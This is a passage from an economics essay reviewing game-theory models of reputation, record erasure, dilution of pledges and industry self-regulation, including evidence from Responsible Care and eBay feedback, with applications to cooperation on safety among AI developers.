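The current version keeps the falling interior equilibrium but describes it as "a moving coordination threshold". It rejects both the view that more honesty must raise cooperation in every equilibrium and the view that honesty is harmful. The November version claimed much more, and the algebra supports the change. The remaining result is correct, but it concerns how much cooperation players must expect before cooperation can sustain itself, and we can infer little from it about how much cooperation there will be.

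The revision also corrects how the model treats players who value the future less than the present. The November version multiplied b by the discount factor δ everywhere, which shrank the immediate temptation along with the later reward. Only the later reward should shrink, so the advantage of cooperating with an honest elder becomes 1 − b + δbq. If δ is 0.9 and b is 3, full cooperation by the young requires an honest share of 59% instead of 50%, and the low equilibrium survives until 74%. If δ is at or below 1 − 1/b, no strategic player cooperates, whatever the honest share. The grim strategy fails below the same value in an endless game.

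### What the model leaves out

The results assume that strategic players weigh outcomes by their probability. Li and Lukyanov also consider a player who judges each action by the worst elder it could be facing. If the player cooperates, the worst case is a strategic elder, against whom it loses ℓ and gets nothing in return. Such a player always defects, even if nearly everybody is honest, so adding honest players would not change strategic behaviour.

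The model assumes that marks are never wrong. If they could be, one mistaken mark could lead to others. Suppose 1% of honest young players who have done nothing wrong get a mark by mistake. They still cooperate in old age, but their honest young partners see the mark and defect. These partners then get marks too, because they defected against cooperators. When they are old, their own honest young partners defect against them in the same way. The chain ends only when it reaches a strategic player, who defects in old age, so the partner who punishes it gets no mark.

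If ε is the error rate, the model's rules imply that the share of honest old players with a mark settles at

ε / (1 − π + πε).

With ε at 1%, this is 2.5% when π is 60%, 9% when π is 90%, and 50% when π is 99%. Here more honest players do lead to less cooperation with honest elders, and the outcome is stable. But it results from a flaw in the marking rule that a record-keeper could fix by not marking players who defect against a marked partner. It also requires honest players to be as rigid as the model assumes, punishing every marked partner regardless of how it got its mark.

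Another simplification is that players live for only two periods, so every strategic player ends its career by defecting, and the only reward for good behaviour is a chance to exploit someone once. In their October paper, Li and Lukyanov list longer lives as an extension. They expect that players would still defect in their last meeting, but suggest that behaviour in the middle of a career could be more complicated. A player with many meetings ahead could use a good record to earn repeated cooperation, which might be worth more than one successful betrayal. Leaving out longer lives is a substantial omission for AI developers, because they have no fixed last meeting.

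The model also lets only one later partner see the record. If players lived longer, a public record could expose a defector to everyone it met afterwards, which would make defecting less attractive. But more meetings and more observers do not guarantee cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) study a large population with overlapping generations, where records show a player's own past actions but not what its partners did. They find that if actions are substitutes, cooperation is impossible in any strict equilibrium, meaning one where each player would do worse by changing its choice. Cooperation is also impossible if players can erase their own records, which Li and Lukyanov's players cannot do. Since actions within a meeting are substitutes whenever b is above 2, the high equilibrium may not survive in a population with that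 kind of record.

### How the past binds later generations

In Li and Lukyanov's model, the previous generation's conduct matters only because it affects how likely a clear elder is to be honest. If many strategic elders defected in their youth, many of them have marks, so the remaining clear elders are safer partners. With π at 60%, a clear elder is honest with probability 79% if no strategic elder cooperated in its youth, and 60% if they all did.

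Young players' expectations of the next generation matter far more. In the region with three equilibria, cooperating now is worthwhile for all young players, however badly their elders behaved, if they expect all of their successors to cooperate with clear partners, but it is worthwhile for none of them if they expect only honest successors to do so. A population could therefore leave the low equilibrium within one generation if its expectations changed, but the model does not explain what would change them.

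Acemoglu and Jackson (2015), in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*, offer an explanation based on visible acts. Each player chooses once, and that choice applies to two interactions, one with the previous generation and one with the next. In the basic version, the best response to a cooperator is to cooperate, and the risk is cooperating with someone who does not. Players see only an unreliable signal of what most of the previous generation did, but a few players are prominent, and all later generations see exactly what those players did. A few players are also committed in advance, half to cooperating and half to not cooperating.

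A player cooperates if the chance that its partners will cooperate, averaged over the two meetings, is at least α/(α + β), where α is the loss from cooperating alone and β is the gain from cooperating together. Suppose that both meetings count equally, that 5% of players are committed to cooperating and 5% to refusing, and that the strongest signals are four times as likely after one action as after the other. In the most cooperative equilibrium, all uncommitted players then cooperate after a visible act of cooperation if this threshold is at most 89%, and none do after a visible refusal if it is above 56%. When the threshold is between these values, uncommitted players follow the last prominent player until another one acts differently.

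This happens because people interpret unclear evidence based on what they already expect. They see a bad signal as noise after a prominent player has cooperated, and a good signal as noise after one has refused. More accurate signals can therefore make a cooperative norm harder to sustain, because people can no longer explain away bad ones.

More committed players can also weaken the norm. If the share committed to each action doubles to 10%, full cooperation after a visible good act holds only up to a required chance of 80%, because a bad signal is more likely to be true. Half of the added players never cooperate, so this result is not evidence against honesty.

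When cooperation is too risky for the norm to hold completely, the norm fades because each generation after a prominent cooperator is a little less confident that its elder cooperated. The first player knows this for certain. The second has only a signal of what its elder did, and the third must also allow for the possibility that its elder saw a bad signal and gave up on cooperating.

A prominent player can sometimes end a bad norm deliberately. Acemoglu and Jackson give the example of Nelson Mandela, who wore the jersey of South Africa's rugby team, long a symbol of apartheid, when he presented the team with the 1995 World Cup trophy. In their model, such a gesture works partly because the next generation knows that later generations will also have seen it. If only the next generation sees the act, a player has less reason to cooperate. A stigma that only one partner sees cannot coordinate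 expectations this way.

Acemoglu and Jackson extend their results on leadership to the prisoner's dilemma, but only when b − 1 is no larger than the loss from being exploited. Li and Lukyanov's case with three equilibria does not meet that condition, so those results may not apply to it.

Hidden acts can also constrain later generations. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993, a working paper published as a journal article in 1996) studies agents who are honest, dishonest or opportunistic. An employer gives an agent valuable work only if it trusts the agent not to cheat. The employer only sometimes finds out that an agent has cheated before, and it does not know how long the agent has been around. Opportunists stay honest if a clean record will earn them trust and otherwise cheat. The same population can therefore settle into either low or high corruption.

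Suppose that 40% of agents are honest, 10% are dishonest and 50% are opportunists. Employers discover half of those who have cheated, 90% of agents stay on from one period to the next, and employers trust an agent only if they are at least 80% sure it will deal honestly. When opportunists behave well, an agent with a clean record is 94% likely to deal honestly, so employers trust it. Now suppose that a brief, unusually large temptation leads every opportunist to cheat once. They then keep cheating because their reputations are already damaged, and the chance that an agent with a clean record will deal honestly drops to 62%. Even if every newcomer behaved well from then on, that chance would not rise back above 80% until the eighth period.

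Newcomers will not behave well for that long without being trusted. If cheating gains an agent 0.35 per period, trust is worth 1 per period, and agents value the next period at 95% of this one, a newcomer does better by cheating from the start. The next newcomers face the same suspicion and make the same choice, so corruption continues after nearly all of the original cheats have left. With these numbers, a one-period crackdown does not end it, because agents return to cheating as soon as the crackdown is over.

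The two models differ on the effect of past defection because they record it differently. In Li and Lukyanov's model, every betrayal of a cooperator is recorded, so a bad past makes the remaining clean records more convincing. Half of the cheats in this example of Tirole's model go undetected, so a bad past makes clean records suspect, including those of people who had no part in it.

Tirole applies the same reasoning to a company whose customers see only the average quality of its products. After a period of lax management, a company that dismisses only the dishonest workers it catches may never recover its reputation. It may be able to recover only by replacing its whole workforce, including the honest workers, if it can afford to.

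A larger share of honest agents also helps in Tirole's model. In the numerical example, once honest agents make up more than about 69% of the population, employers trust a clean record even if every opportunist cheats. Opportunists then have a reason to keep their records clean, and the corrupt outcome disappears. Similarly, the low equilibrium in Li and Lukyanov's model disappears when π passes two thirds.

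## Other ways in which more cooperators or more pledges can weaken cooperation

The tipping point in Li and Lukyanov's model is a weak reason to worry that more honest players could weaken cooperation. There are better arguments, and the strongest concerns markets in which a cheater can leave its partner and start again with a stranger who knows nothing about its past.

### Partners who are easy to replace

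If all players cooperate with new partners and nobody can look up a stranger's past, a player can gain by cheating and then changing partners. When b is 1.5 and players value the next round at 90% of this one, cooperating for ever is worth 10, while cheating once and then cooperating with a new partner is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 10, or 10.5. If new partners always spent their first round defecting, cheating would be worth only 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 10, or 9.6, which is less than cooperating for ever.

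*The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray, 2023) explains why such a waiting period is hard to maintain. Any two new partners would rather skip it, as long as everyone else observes it. If every pair skips it, starting again with a new partner carries little penalty, and cooperation collapses.

Ghosh and Ray (1996) found that the presence of bad partners can solve this problem. In their model, some players are patient, while others care only about the current round and so always defect. Partners stay together for as long as both want to. A patient player who cheats must return to the pool of strangers, where finding another patient partner may take several attempts. The risk of meeting a bad partner also gives each new pair its own reason to start with low stakes, as when a lender gives a new client a small "testing loan".

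Ghosh and Ray (2023) prove that a cooperative norm that no pair would want to renegotiate exists only if the patient share of the pool is below a threshold. If the stakes are fixed, for example, cheating a new stranger every round earns b times the patient share, while steady cooperation earns at most 1. The patient share must then be below 1/b, which is 67% when b is 1.5 and 33% when b is 3.

This theorem limits how many good partners a population can have, but those good partners are patient strategic players. It does not cover commitment types.

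Rob and Yang (2006), in *Long-Term Relationships as Safeguards*, do include such types. Their population has good types (who always cooperate), bad types (who always defect), and strategic types. Everyone leaves a partner who defects, and one partnership in ten ends by chance each round. Their worked example sets b at 1.5 and ℓ at 0.5, in the units of the payoff table, and players value the next round at 90% of this one. Their formulas give the following results when there are no bad types.

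| Share of good types | How often strategic players defect against a new partner | Cooperation by all players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59% | 86% |
| 60% | 76% | 86% |
| 80% | 93% | 86% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% |

When the share of committed cooperators is between 30% and about 86%, adding more does not change total cooperation, because strategic players defect just often enough to cancel them out. Each row shows the only equilibrium in which players treat all new partners alike and leave after any defection. In the first three rows, the equilibrium also corrects itself, because if more strategic players defected, strangers would become worse partners and players would have more reason to build lasting relationships.

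In an exception to the classical view, having more honest players makes strategic players behave worse, even without a tipping point. Total cooperation does not fall, however, and it rises again once honest players exceed 86%.

Rob and Yang have a similar result about bad types. When between 14% and 70% of players are bad, there is an equilibrium in which all the others cooperate, so reducing the bad share from 30% to 14% raises total cooperation from 70% to 86%. Reducing it further, to 10%, does not increase total cooperation even in the best equilibrium, because some strategic players start defecting against strangers. Rob and Yang therefore show that having too few bad types can stop cooperation from rising, but not that it makes total cooperation fall.

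A small share of bad types is enough because nobody stays with them, so they accumulate among the players looking for a partner. When they are 14% of the population, they are 49% of those players.

The best reply to this argument is that records prevent a fresh start. In these models, a new partner can't tell a returning cheater from anyone else in the pool. If the partner could see what the cheater had done, as in Li and Lukyanov's model, leaving would hurt the cheater however many cooperators were in the pool.

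Other things that make starting again with a new partner less attractive can also take the place of bad types. Ghosh and Ray mention expensive gifts between new partners, such as engagement rings and lavish business dinners, and networks that deal only with their own members. In *Information and Enforcement in Informal Credit Markets* (Ghosh and Ray, 2016), lenders with too few natural defaulters among their customers can compensate by refusing some borrowers at random. In *Preference-based Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Jung, 2007), players differ in ability and want partners of their own kind, which makes suitable partners scarce enough for the whole population to cooperate without any bad types.

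The effect therefore depends on how hard it is to replace a good partner. Some evidence from trade supports this. A study that Ghosh and Ray cite found that when political violence disrupted rose exports from Kenya, exporters cut their promised deliveries less for older clients than for newer ones. A company that faces the same few well-known rivals every year cannot replace them, so the argument has little force in that case.

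Bad types help cooperation only if good partners can stay together. *Anonymous Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies players who meet anonymously and at random, some of whom may be committed to a single action. If the number of committed players is uncertain and no number is much more likely than the next, players in a prisoner's dilemma almost always defect. A strategic player who defects makes the population look as if it had one more committed defector, which others can hardly notice, let alone punish. In related work, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that large groups with a few bad players need communication to cooperate, although groups of only rational players do not.

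### When one player's restraint lets another relax

In the payoff table, a company that slows down alone cannot make its rival's choice worse, because the rival would have kept going anyway. Free riding does more damage when players would take some care out of self-interest but take less when others take more.

Pollution is the standard example. Suppose that two countries each gain 12e − e²/2 from emitting e units, and each lose E²/2, where E is their total emissions. If one country emits x, the other does best by emitting (12 − x)/2. When both do this, each emits 4, for a total of 8, and each gets a payoff of 8.

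If the first country commits to emitting only 2, the second increases its emissions from 4 to 5. This offsets half of the first country's cut, so total emissions fall only from 8 to 7. The first country's payoff drops to −2.5, while the second's rises to 23.

In 1991, the economist Michael Hoel showed that a unilateral emission cut can even raise total emissions if the countries negotiate afterwards. In the same example, if neither country had cut its emissions yet, both would sign an agreement to emit 2.4 each, since each would then get 14.4. But once the first country has committed to emitting 2, the second gets 23 without any agreement, so it will refuse, and total emissions will stay at 7 instead of falling to 4.8. The second country would accept only an agreement that paid it or required the first to cut even further.

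This requires the first country to keep to its cut even if the talks fail. It could avoid the problem by offering to cut only if the other country does too. Unconditional cooperators have the same weakness in repeated games.

Restraint can also increase total harm if it moves an activity to someone less careful, which is a common worry about racing between AI developers. For example, suppose a careful company stops offering a service, and half of its customers move to a rival that does three times as much harm per customer. Total harm rises by 50%. If the rival did less than twice as much harm per customer, the total would fall. Whether restraint increases harm therefore depends on how many customers move and how much more harm the rival does per customer.

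Companies can also free-ride on each other's reputations. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when an industry fails to regulate itself, the consequences often fall on the industry as a whole rather than on individual firms. If the public cannot tell companies apart, one company's spending on safety improves the reputation of all, so the others have less reason to spend. Jennifer Nash, writing about trade associations' environmental codes, notes that firms can enjoy many of the collective benefits of membership without joining. A very large company may still act alone because it receives so much of the benefit itself. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, give Du Pont as an example in the chemical industry.

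### More signatures but no more honest companies

When more companies sign a pledge, the share of signers that are honest can fall. Suppose five honest companies and one strategic company have signed, and none can tell whether a partner is honest or strategic. The honest share is 5/6, or 83%. If six more strategic companies sign, it drops to 5/12, or 42%, although no company has become less honest.

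In Li and Lukyanov's model with b at 3, lowering the honest share from 83% to 42% reduces cooperation across all meetings and both ages from 92% to 37%. An honest share of 83% is too high for the low equilibrium, so the only outcome is that all young strategic players cooperate with clear partners. A share of 42% is too low for the high equilibrium, so the only outcome is that none of them do. This is an illustration, not one of Li and Lukyanov's results, and it applies a model of a large population to a small group. In a small group, the honest share among a strategic signer's possible partners is higher because the signer itself is excluded. It is 5/5 (100%) at first and 5/11 (45%) afterwards, and these shares lead to the same two outcomes.

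Cooperation can give way to defection suddenly as more companies sign. With seven signers, 71% of whom are honest, cooperation is still the only outcome. With eight or nine, the outcome depends on what the companies expect of one another. With eleven or more, defection is the only outcome.

Dilution does harm only if signing earns newcomers trust they did not have before. If the first six companies were already dealing with the other six and could not tell the two groups apart, the honest share was already 42% and the new signatures change nothing. If the original signers can still recognize one another, they can keep cooperating among themselves.

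Dilution also fits the classical theory, because cooperation falls together with the honest share. It would be a mistake to count every signatory as an honest company. Making the pledge hard for strategic companies to sign can prevent dilution. If an entry audit kept out five of the six newcomers, the honest share would be 71%. Signing might also change how some newcomers behave, for instance by giving customers a specific promise to hold them to. The example leaves out this possibility, which is the best argument for letting more companies sign.

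### When everyone seems honest

A strategic company gains less by looking honest if people already think it is honest. Suppose honest companies always take a certain safety step and half of strategic companies do. Taking the step raises the estimated chance that a company is honest from 50% to 67%, but an estimate that starts at 95% rises only to 97%.

When others are likely to notice a breach, however, a good reputation gives a company a strong reason to behave well. If only strategic companies commit breaches, one visible breach reduces to zero the estimated chance that a company is committed, so a company has more to lose if that estimate was 95% than if it was 50%. The danger is that people who trust nearly everyone stop checking for breaches.

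A simple inspection game shows what happens then. Suppose a check costs a customer 2 and prevents harm of 100 if it finds a breach. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is at least 2%. Every strategic company would cheat if customers never checked. Constant checking, with a large enough penalty, would stop them all, but then the checks would be a waste of money. In equilibrium, customers check some of the time and exactly 2% of all companies cheat.

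That figure does not depend on the share of honest companies, as long as at least 2% of companies are strategic. One in ten strategic companies cheats when 80% of companies are honest, one in five when 90% are, and half when 96% are. As in Rob and Yang's model, strategic companies behave worse as honest companies become more common.

This result depends on customers deciding for themselves whether a check is worth the cost. An auditor who has to check a fixed share of companies would not check less as trust grew. If that share were high enough, no strategic company would cheat, whatever proportion of companies were honest.

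### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, a programme created in 1989 by the American chemical industry's main trade association, is an example of a pledge with little checking. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. People living more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish individual companies from the industry, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

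The association required all its members to adopt the programme, so membership revealed little about which companies were committed to it. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not set emissions levels. Companies assessed their own progress each year, without outside verification. When King and Lenox wrote about the programme in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet its requirements.

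King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 took part in 1990 and 160 in 1996. To measure each facility's performance, they weighted its toxic emissions by how dangerous the chemicals were, then compared the result with the level expected for a facility of its size in its part of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and so were companies in dirtier parts of the industry. Dirty companies have the most to hide but also the most to learn from others, so this does not show that the members were insincere. Dirtier companies were overrepresented from the start. King and Lenox found no sign that they rushed to join later or that cleaner ones left, so the membership did not become more diluted over time.

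King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than other companies. They suggest that such a programme can act as a "smoke screen". Outsiders could learn something from the differences if each company responded to public pressure in its own way, but a common code makes companies look alike, and poor performers can point to their membership as a sign of concern.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reach a more negative conclusion in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Firms chose whether to join the programme, so comparing members with non-members could confuse the programme's effect with the kind of firm that joined. To address this, they predicted participation from other information, including characteristics of a firm's other plants and whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme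 began.

They estimate that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across all the plants they studied, so the increase equalled roughly four years of lost progress. The estimate is reliable only if the information used to predict participation is not linked to pollution in some other way, which is questionable because a firm's plants share the same management. Still, neither study supports the view that the pledge reduced pollution while companies were assessing themselves.

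The association later added third-party certification, which became mandatory from 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) compared participating plants before and after this change with other chemical plants that never had to meet the requirement. A later version of the study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and also accounted for companies choosing whether to participate. It found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions.

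This result does not rule out a small effect, or a larger one at some plants. It may also reflect what the auditors checked. If certification, like the original codes, covered procedures rather than emission levels, a plant could pass without polluting less.

King is more positive about the programme. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King cites a federal government report that says King and Lenox's research helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The emissions data give little support to that claim. But King also writes that effective programmes need more than impartial checks. They discipline members through pressure from nongovernmental organizations or the threat of government regulation, so a company that fails a check has something to lose.

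## The case for keeping breaches on the record

A failed check deters a company only if others still know about the failure when they next deal with it. Li and Lukyanov's model can represent the loss of this knowledge by letting a stigma disappear with probability ρ before the player's next meeting and changing nothing else. At the model's stable equilibria, clearing stigmas reduces cooperation by strategic players, except where all or none of them cooperate, in which case it leaves cooperation unchanged up to a point. The results are bleaker in other models, where companies erase their own records.

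### Marks that disappear at random

Clearing weakens cooperation in two ways. First, defecting costs less. A strategic young player who betrays an honest elder normally gives up bq, its expected gain from exploiting a partner in old age. If the mark may disappear, it gives up only (1 − ρ)bq. Cooperating with an honest elder is then better than defecting by

1 − b + (1 − ρ)bq.

Second, clearing breaches makes a clear record less informative about the player who has it. The chance that a strategic elder has a clear record rises from 1 − π(1 − x) to 1 − π(1 − ρ)(1 − x), so a young player who cooperates with an elder whose record is clear is more likely to be exploited.

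With a temptation b of 1.5 and an honest share π of 45%, the model has one equilibrium, which is stable until clearing removes all strategic cooperation. The table shows how cooperation by the young changes at these values.

| Chance of clearing, ρ | Strategic young who cooperate with a clear elder (x) | All young who do so (q) | Cooperation by the young in all meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 85% | 79% |
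| 10% | 48% | 71% | 63% |
| 20% | 19% | 56% | 47% |
| 26% | 0% | 45% | 37% |

Clearing one mark in ten therefore reduces cooperation by strategic players by a third, from 72% to 48%. The direct effect is mostly that players lose less by defecting. If they still expected 72% of the next generation's strategic players to cooperate, this would reduce their own share to 60%, and the less reliable clear records would lower it by only one more point. The rest of the fall occurs because each generation expects less cooperation from the next, which makes a clear record less valuable, and this continues until the share stops falling.

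Beyond 26%, clearing more marks raises the figure in the last column again, to 45% when every mark is cleared. The figure rises because honest young players, who no longer see a warning, cooperate with elders who exploit them, so the increase is not an improvement.

When b is 3 and π is 60%, clearing one mark in ten raises the tipping point between the model's two stable outcomes from 24% to 76%. If strategic players expected half of the others to cooperate, they would all end up cooperating if no marks were cleared, but none would if one in ten were. Once the clearing rate, ρ, exceeds about 11%, full cooperation by the young is no longer an equilibrium.

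Clearing can destroy full cooperation, even though nobody has a mark to clear when everyone cooperates, because each player's choice depends on what would happen if they defected. If everyone else cooperates, cooperating with an honest elder is better than defecting by 1 − ρb, which is 0.7 when ρ is 10% and 0.64 when it is 12%. The most exposed player loses 1 by cooperating with a strategic elder. With 60% of elders honest, that player's expected gain from cooperating is 0.42 when ρ is 10% and 0.38 when it is 12%, against an expected loss of 0.40. This small increase in leniency is therefore enough to make the player defect.

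The high equilibrium can withstand more clearing when more players are honest. With b at 3, the limit on ρ is 11% when 60% of players are honest, 25% when 80% are, and 30% when 90% are. But the limit always stays below 1/b, which is 33% here. Above 1/b, no strategic player cooperates, however many honest players there are.

In the November version of the paper, Li and Lukyanov stated that clearing breaches lowers the cutoff or leaves it unchanged. They now recognise that the cutoff rises at a tipping point. The practical conclusion is the same, because a higher tipping point makes cooperation harder to reach.

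The main weakness of this argument is that clearing records can't help in the model. Innocent players never have marks, and every marked elder will defect in its last meeting whatever its record shows. Clearing a record can therefore hide a warning, but it can't restore cooperation with anyone who would return it. The model gives an idea of the harm clearing may do, but a fair comparison would also need to include mistaken marks or players who can reform.

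### A company that erases its own breaches

In Li and Lukyanov's model, only chance can clear a marked player's record. Many companies can remove bad entries themselves, for instance by paying an unhappy customer to delete a review. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, studies a firm that can remove any entry from its record at a small cost. An honest firm always supplies high quality and never erases anything. An opportunistic firm (the strategic type) does whatever is most profitable. The firm meets a new customer each period. Customers see the entries that remain, but they don't know how old the firm is or how many entries it has erased.

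Suppose a firm earns 1 if a customer trusts it and it supplies high quality, and 1.5 if it cheats that customer by supplying low quality. If the customer doesn't trust it, it earns −0.5 from high quality and 0 from low quality, so high quality always costs it 0.5. Erasing an entry costs 0.1, and customers trust a firm if they think high quality is at least 50% likely.

If firms could erase breaches from their records and customers knew that every firm was opportunistic, customers would trust none of them. A firm with the best possible reputation would cheat, erase the breach and keep its reputation. Customers would expect this and refuse to trust it, so no firm would have a reason to build such a reputation.

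Honest firms change this by making the length of a record informative. A firm that cheats and then erases the entry adds nothing to its record, so a long list of good entries suggests honesty. This gives opportunistic firms some reason to supply high quality. Yet Pei proves that if firms last long enough, an opportunistic firm earns almost nothing on average, even if nearly all firms are honest.

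The proof relies on a conflict between incentives and learning. An opportunistic firm gives up 0.4 for each good entry on its record, because high quality costs 0.5, while cheating and erasing the breach costs only 0.1. If the firm puts a weight δ of 0.95 on the next period, each good entry must raise its average future payoff by at least 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02. That payoff can't rise by more than 1.5, so the firm will work on its record for at most 75 periods.

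Customers need longer than that to be convinced. Suppose 90% of firms are honest and firms last 1,000 periods on average. Only one honest firm in a thousand is brand new, while an opportunistic firm that always cheats and erases has an empty record for its whole life. If all opportunistic firms did this, fewer than 1% of firms with empty records would be honest. Short records look suspicious for the same reason. With these numbers, Pei's formulas imply that a firm would need at least 90 good entries before customers were certain it was honest.

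Since 90 is more than 75, opportunistic firms can't all stay hidden. Some must cheat while their records are empty and leave the bad entry in place, which makes the remaining firms with short records look better. But a firm will expose itself only if hiding is worth no more than one dishonest sale with nothing afterwards. That requires customers to trust a firm with an empty record only 7% of the time, which leaves an opportunistic firm with an average payoff of about 0.005. If firms could not erase anything, customers would trust a new firm immediately, and it could earn 1 in every period by supplying high quality.

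Honest firms suffer as well. An honest firm can't earn more than an opportunistic firm with the same costs, because the opportunistic firm could always copy it. The honest firm spends a long time supplying high quality to customers who don't trust it, because other firms can erase their records.

A promise never to erase entries would not help, because opportunistic firms can make it too and customers can't see whether an entry is missing. The model already covers this case if every firm makes the promise and π is the chance that a firm keeps it. In the example, a 10% chance that the promise is false removes nearly all its value. Pei's result also holds when that chance is smaller, if firms live long enough.

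Honest firms might instead commit to showing less, such as only their last ten sales, so that a short record would no longer count against them. Pei considers every such policy and finds that none lets an opportunistic firm earn significantly more than it would if nobody showed a record. In the example, a firm without records would earn close to nothing if fewer than half of the firms are honest. If 90% are honest, customers would trust every firm without seeing any records, so firms would do better with no records than with records that some of them can edit.

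The result depends on firms living very long compared with how far ahead they look. If firms become more patient as their lives get longer, reputation fails only when the share of honest firms is below some level. The result also depends on erasures being invisible. A customer who knew how many sales a firm had made could count the missing entries. Similarly, an AI company that takes an old safety policy off its website has erased it in this sense only if nobody kept a copy.

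### Why erasure rules out punishment

In that model, only one long-lived firm has a reputation to protect. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, considers two large populations whose members, all strategic, meet a new partner each round. After each meeting, a player can erase the latest entry in its record, and its next partner sees only what is left.

A player who can erase evidence of its defections never has to accept a worse record than it already has, so others can't punish it for defecting and can only reward it for cooperating. Each reward has to improve the player's prospects further, but those prospects have an upper limit. A player close to the limit has little left to gain, so it keeps defecting and erasing the evidence for the rest of its life.

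This limits how often anyone cooperates. With b at 1.5, ℓ at 0.8 and δ at 0.95, Pei's inequality implies that a player cooperates at most 87 times in its life on average. That is less than 9% of rounds if players last 1,000 rounds and less than 1% if they last 10,000, so very long-lived players almost never cooperate. The theorem still holds if records are noisy or partners misread them, whereas Li and Lukyanov's result requires a record-keeper who makes no mistakes.

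Very short-lived players don't cooperate either, because they have too little future to care about. For players with lives of intermediate length, cooperation depends on whether actions are complements or substitutes. Pei looks for equilibria that survive when players have small private differences in their payoffs. If actions are complements and each player's record depends only on its own conduct, players don't cooperate in any of these equilibria.

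The reason is that the players with the best records defect against everyone. Others would have an incentive to earn such a record only if partners treated these defectors better than players with worse records, who are at least as likely to cooperate. But when actions are complements, cooperating is least attractive with a partner who is sure to defect, so anyone willing to do it would also cooperate with everybody else. Players with the best records are therefore treated no better than others, and nobody has a reason to earn such a record.

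When actions are substitutes, a player gives up less by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. Pei uses this to construct an equilibrium with two groups. Juniors, who have never cooperated, always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with each other. Seniors, who have cooperated at least once, defect against everyone. Becoming a senior is worthwhile as long as there are enough juniors to exploit. If players live too long, most of them are seniors and the equilibrium no longer holds.

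This reverses Heller and Mohlin's finding for players who could not erase anything. If Amodei is right that safety practices are complements, companies may find it easier to sustain good practice when their records are permanent, but Pei's result suggests that they would lose this advantage if each could edit its own record. Both results concern large populations of strangers, so they apply only loosely to a few AI developers who watch one another closely.

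### Feedback that traders could withdraw

Online markets offer some evidence of what people do when they can remove bad marks from their records. From 2004 to 2008, eBay let a buyer and a seller withdraw their feedback on each other if both agreed, to encourage traders to put things right after a bad sale. But a seller who received a negative rating could give the buyer one in return, then offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same.

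Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, examined 573,567 eBay transactions from June 2007. About 16% of buyers' negative ratings were gone four months later, though somewhat less than half of all removed ratings had been withdrawn by mutual agreement. Sellers who had retaliated with a negative rating asked for a mutual withdrawal in 39% of cases, while sellers who had left no rating asked in 16%. Retaliation did not make the request more likely to succeed. The data could not show who had originally behaved badly, so the researchers also ran a laboratory experiment. The final version was published as *Dispute Resolution or Escalation?* (2018).

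In the experiment, 248 participants traded for 60 rounds in one of four versions of a market. Each participant stayed a buyer or a seller throughout and was matched each round with a random partner whose past ratings they could see. In the two versions where both sides could cheat, the buyer chose whether to pay 100 units while the seller chose a quality between 0% and 100%. Each percentage point cost the seller 1 unit and was worth 3 to the buyer. The two then rated each other, and the buyer had a chance to pay late and the seller to improve the quality. In one of these two versions, they could then vote on withdrawing their ratings, and if both agreed, all negative ratings from that trade became positive.

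The table compares the two versions in rounds 11 to 50.

| | No withdrawal | Mutual withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who paid at first | 80% | 57% |
| Average quality at first | 43% | 33% |
| Trades in which both first left a negative rating | 14% | 47% |
| Buyers who never paid but ended with a positive rating | 5% | 50% |
| Sellers with quality below 40% who ended with a positive rating | 2% | 48% |

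The option to withdraw made people behave worse and made the ratings much less useful. The mix of final ratings was almost the same in both markets, so someone who looked only at the totals would not have noticed the problem.

Some of the damage was temporary. When ratings could be withdrawn, late payments added 11 points to the share of buyers who paid, and sellers' improvements added 5 points to average quality. The remaining difference in quality was not statistically significant. Among sellers who had received a negative rating, 68% of those who had not given one improved their product, compared with 34% of those who had. This suggests that some sellers retaliated instead of improving their product.

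Buyers who had paid also mostly resisted the pressure. They insisted that the seller put things right before they would withdraw, even though this meant keeping an undeserved negative rating. Buyers who had not paid usually agreed to withdraw if they had a negative rating of their own to lose. Bolton and colleagues interpret the refusals as a willingness to punish unfair behaviour at one's own expense, which may explain why retaliation did not work better on eBay.

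In the other two versions, only the seller could cheat and only the buyer gave a rating, so sellers could not retaliate. Letting the buyer withdraw a rating had no significant effect on quality in these versions. When the buyer could withdraw a negative rating, 72% of sellers who received one improved their product, compared with 4% when the buyer could not.

The harm may therefore have come from bargaining over the marks rather than from removing them. Bolton, Breuer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fixing feedback revision rules in online markets*, combining results from 192 new participants with the earlier data from markets where both sides could cheat. Under their new rule, once both traders had agreed to allow revisions, each decided alone whether to change the rating it had given, so a trader could no longer improve its own record by changing that rating.

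Mutual withdrawal reduced initial payments by 20 percentage points compared with no withdrawal, but the new rule increased them by 11. It had no significant effect on quality, and ratings were about as accurate as in the market without withdrawal. Traders' profits also varied less from round to round. Bolton and colleagues suggest that revisions helped buyers and sellers learn what the other side considered acceptable. They also found that every platform in their earlier work that had used mutual withdrawal had since abandoned it.

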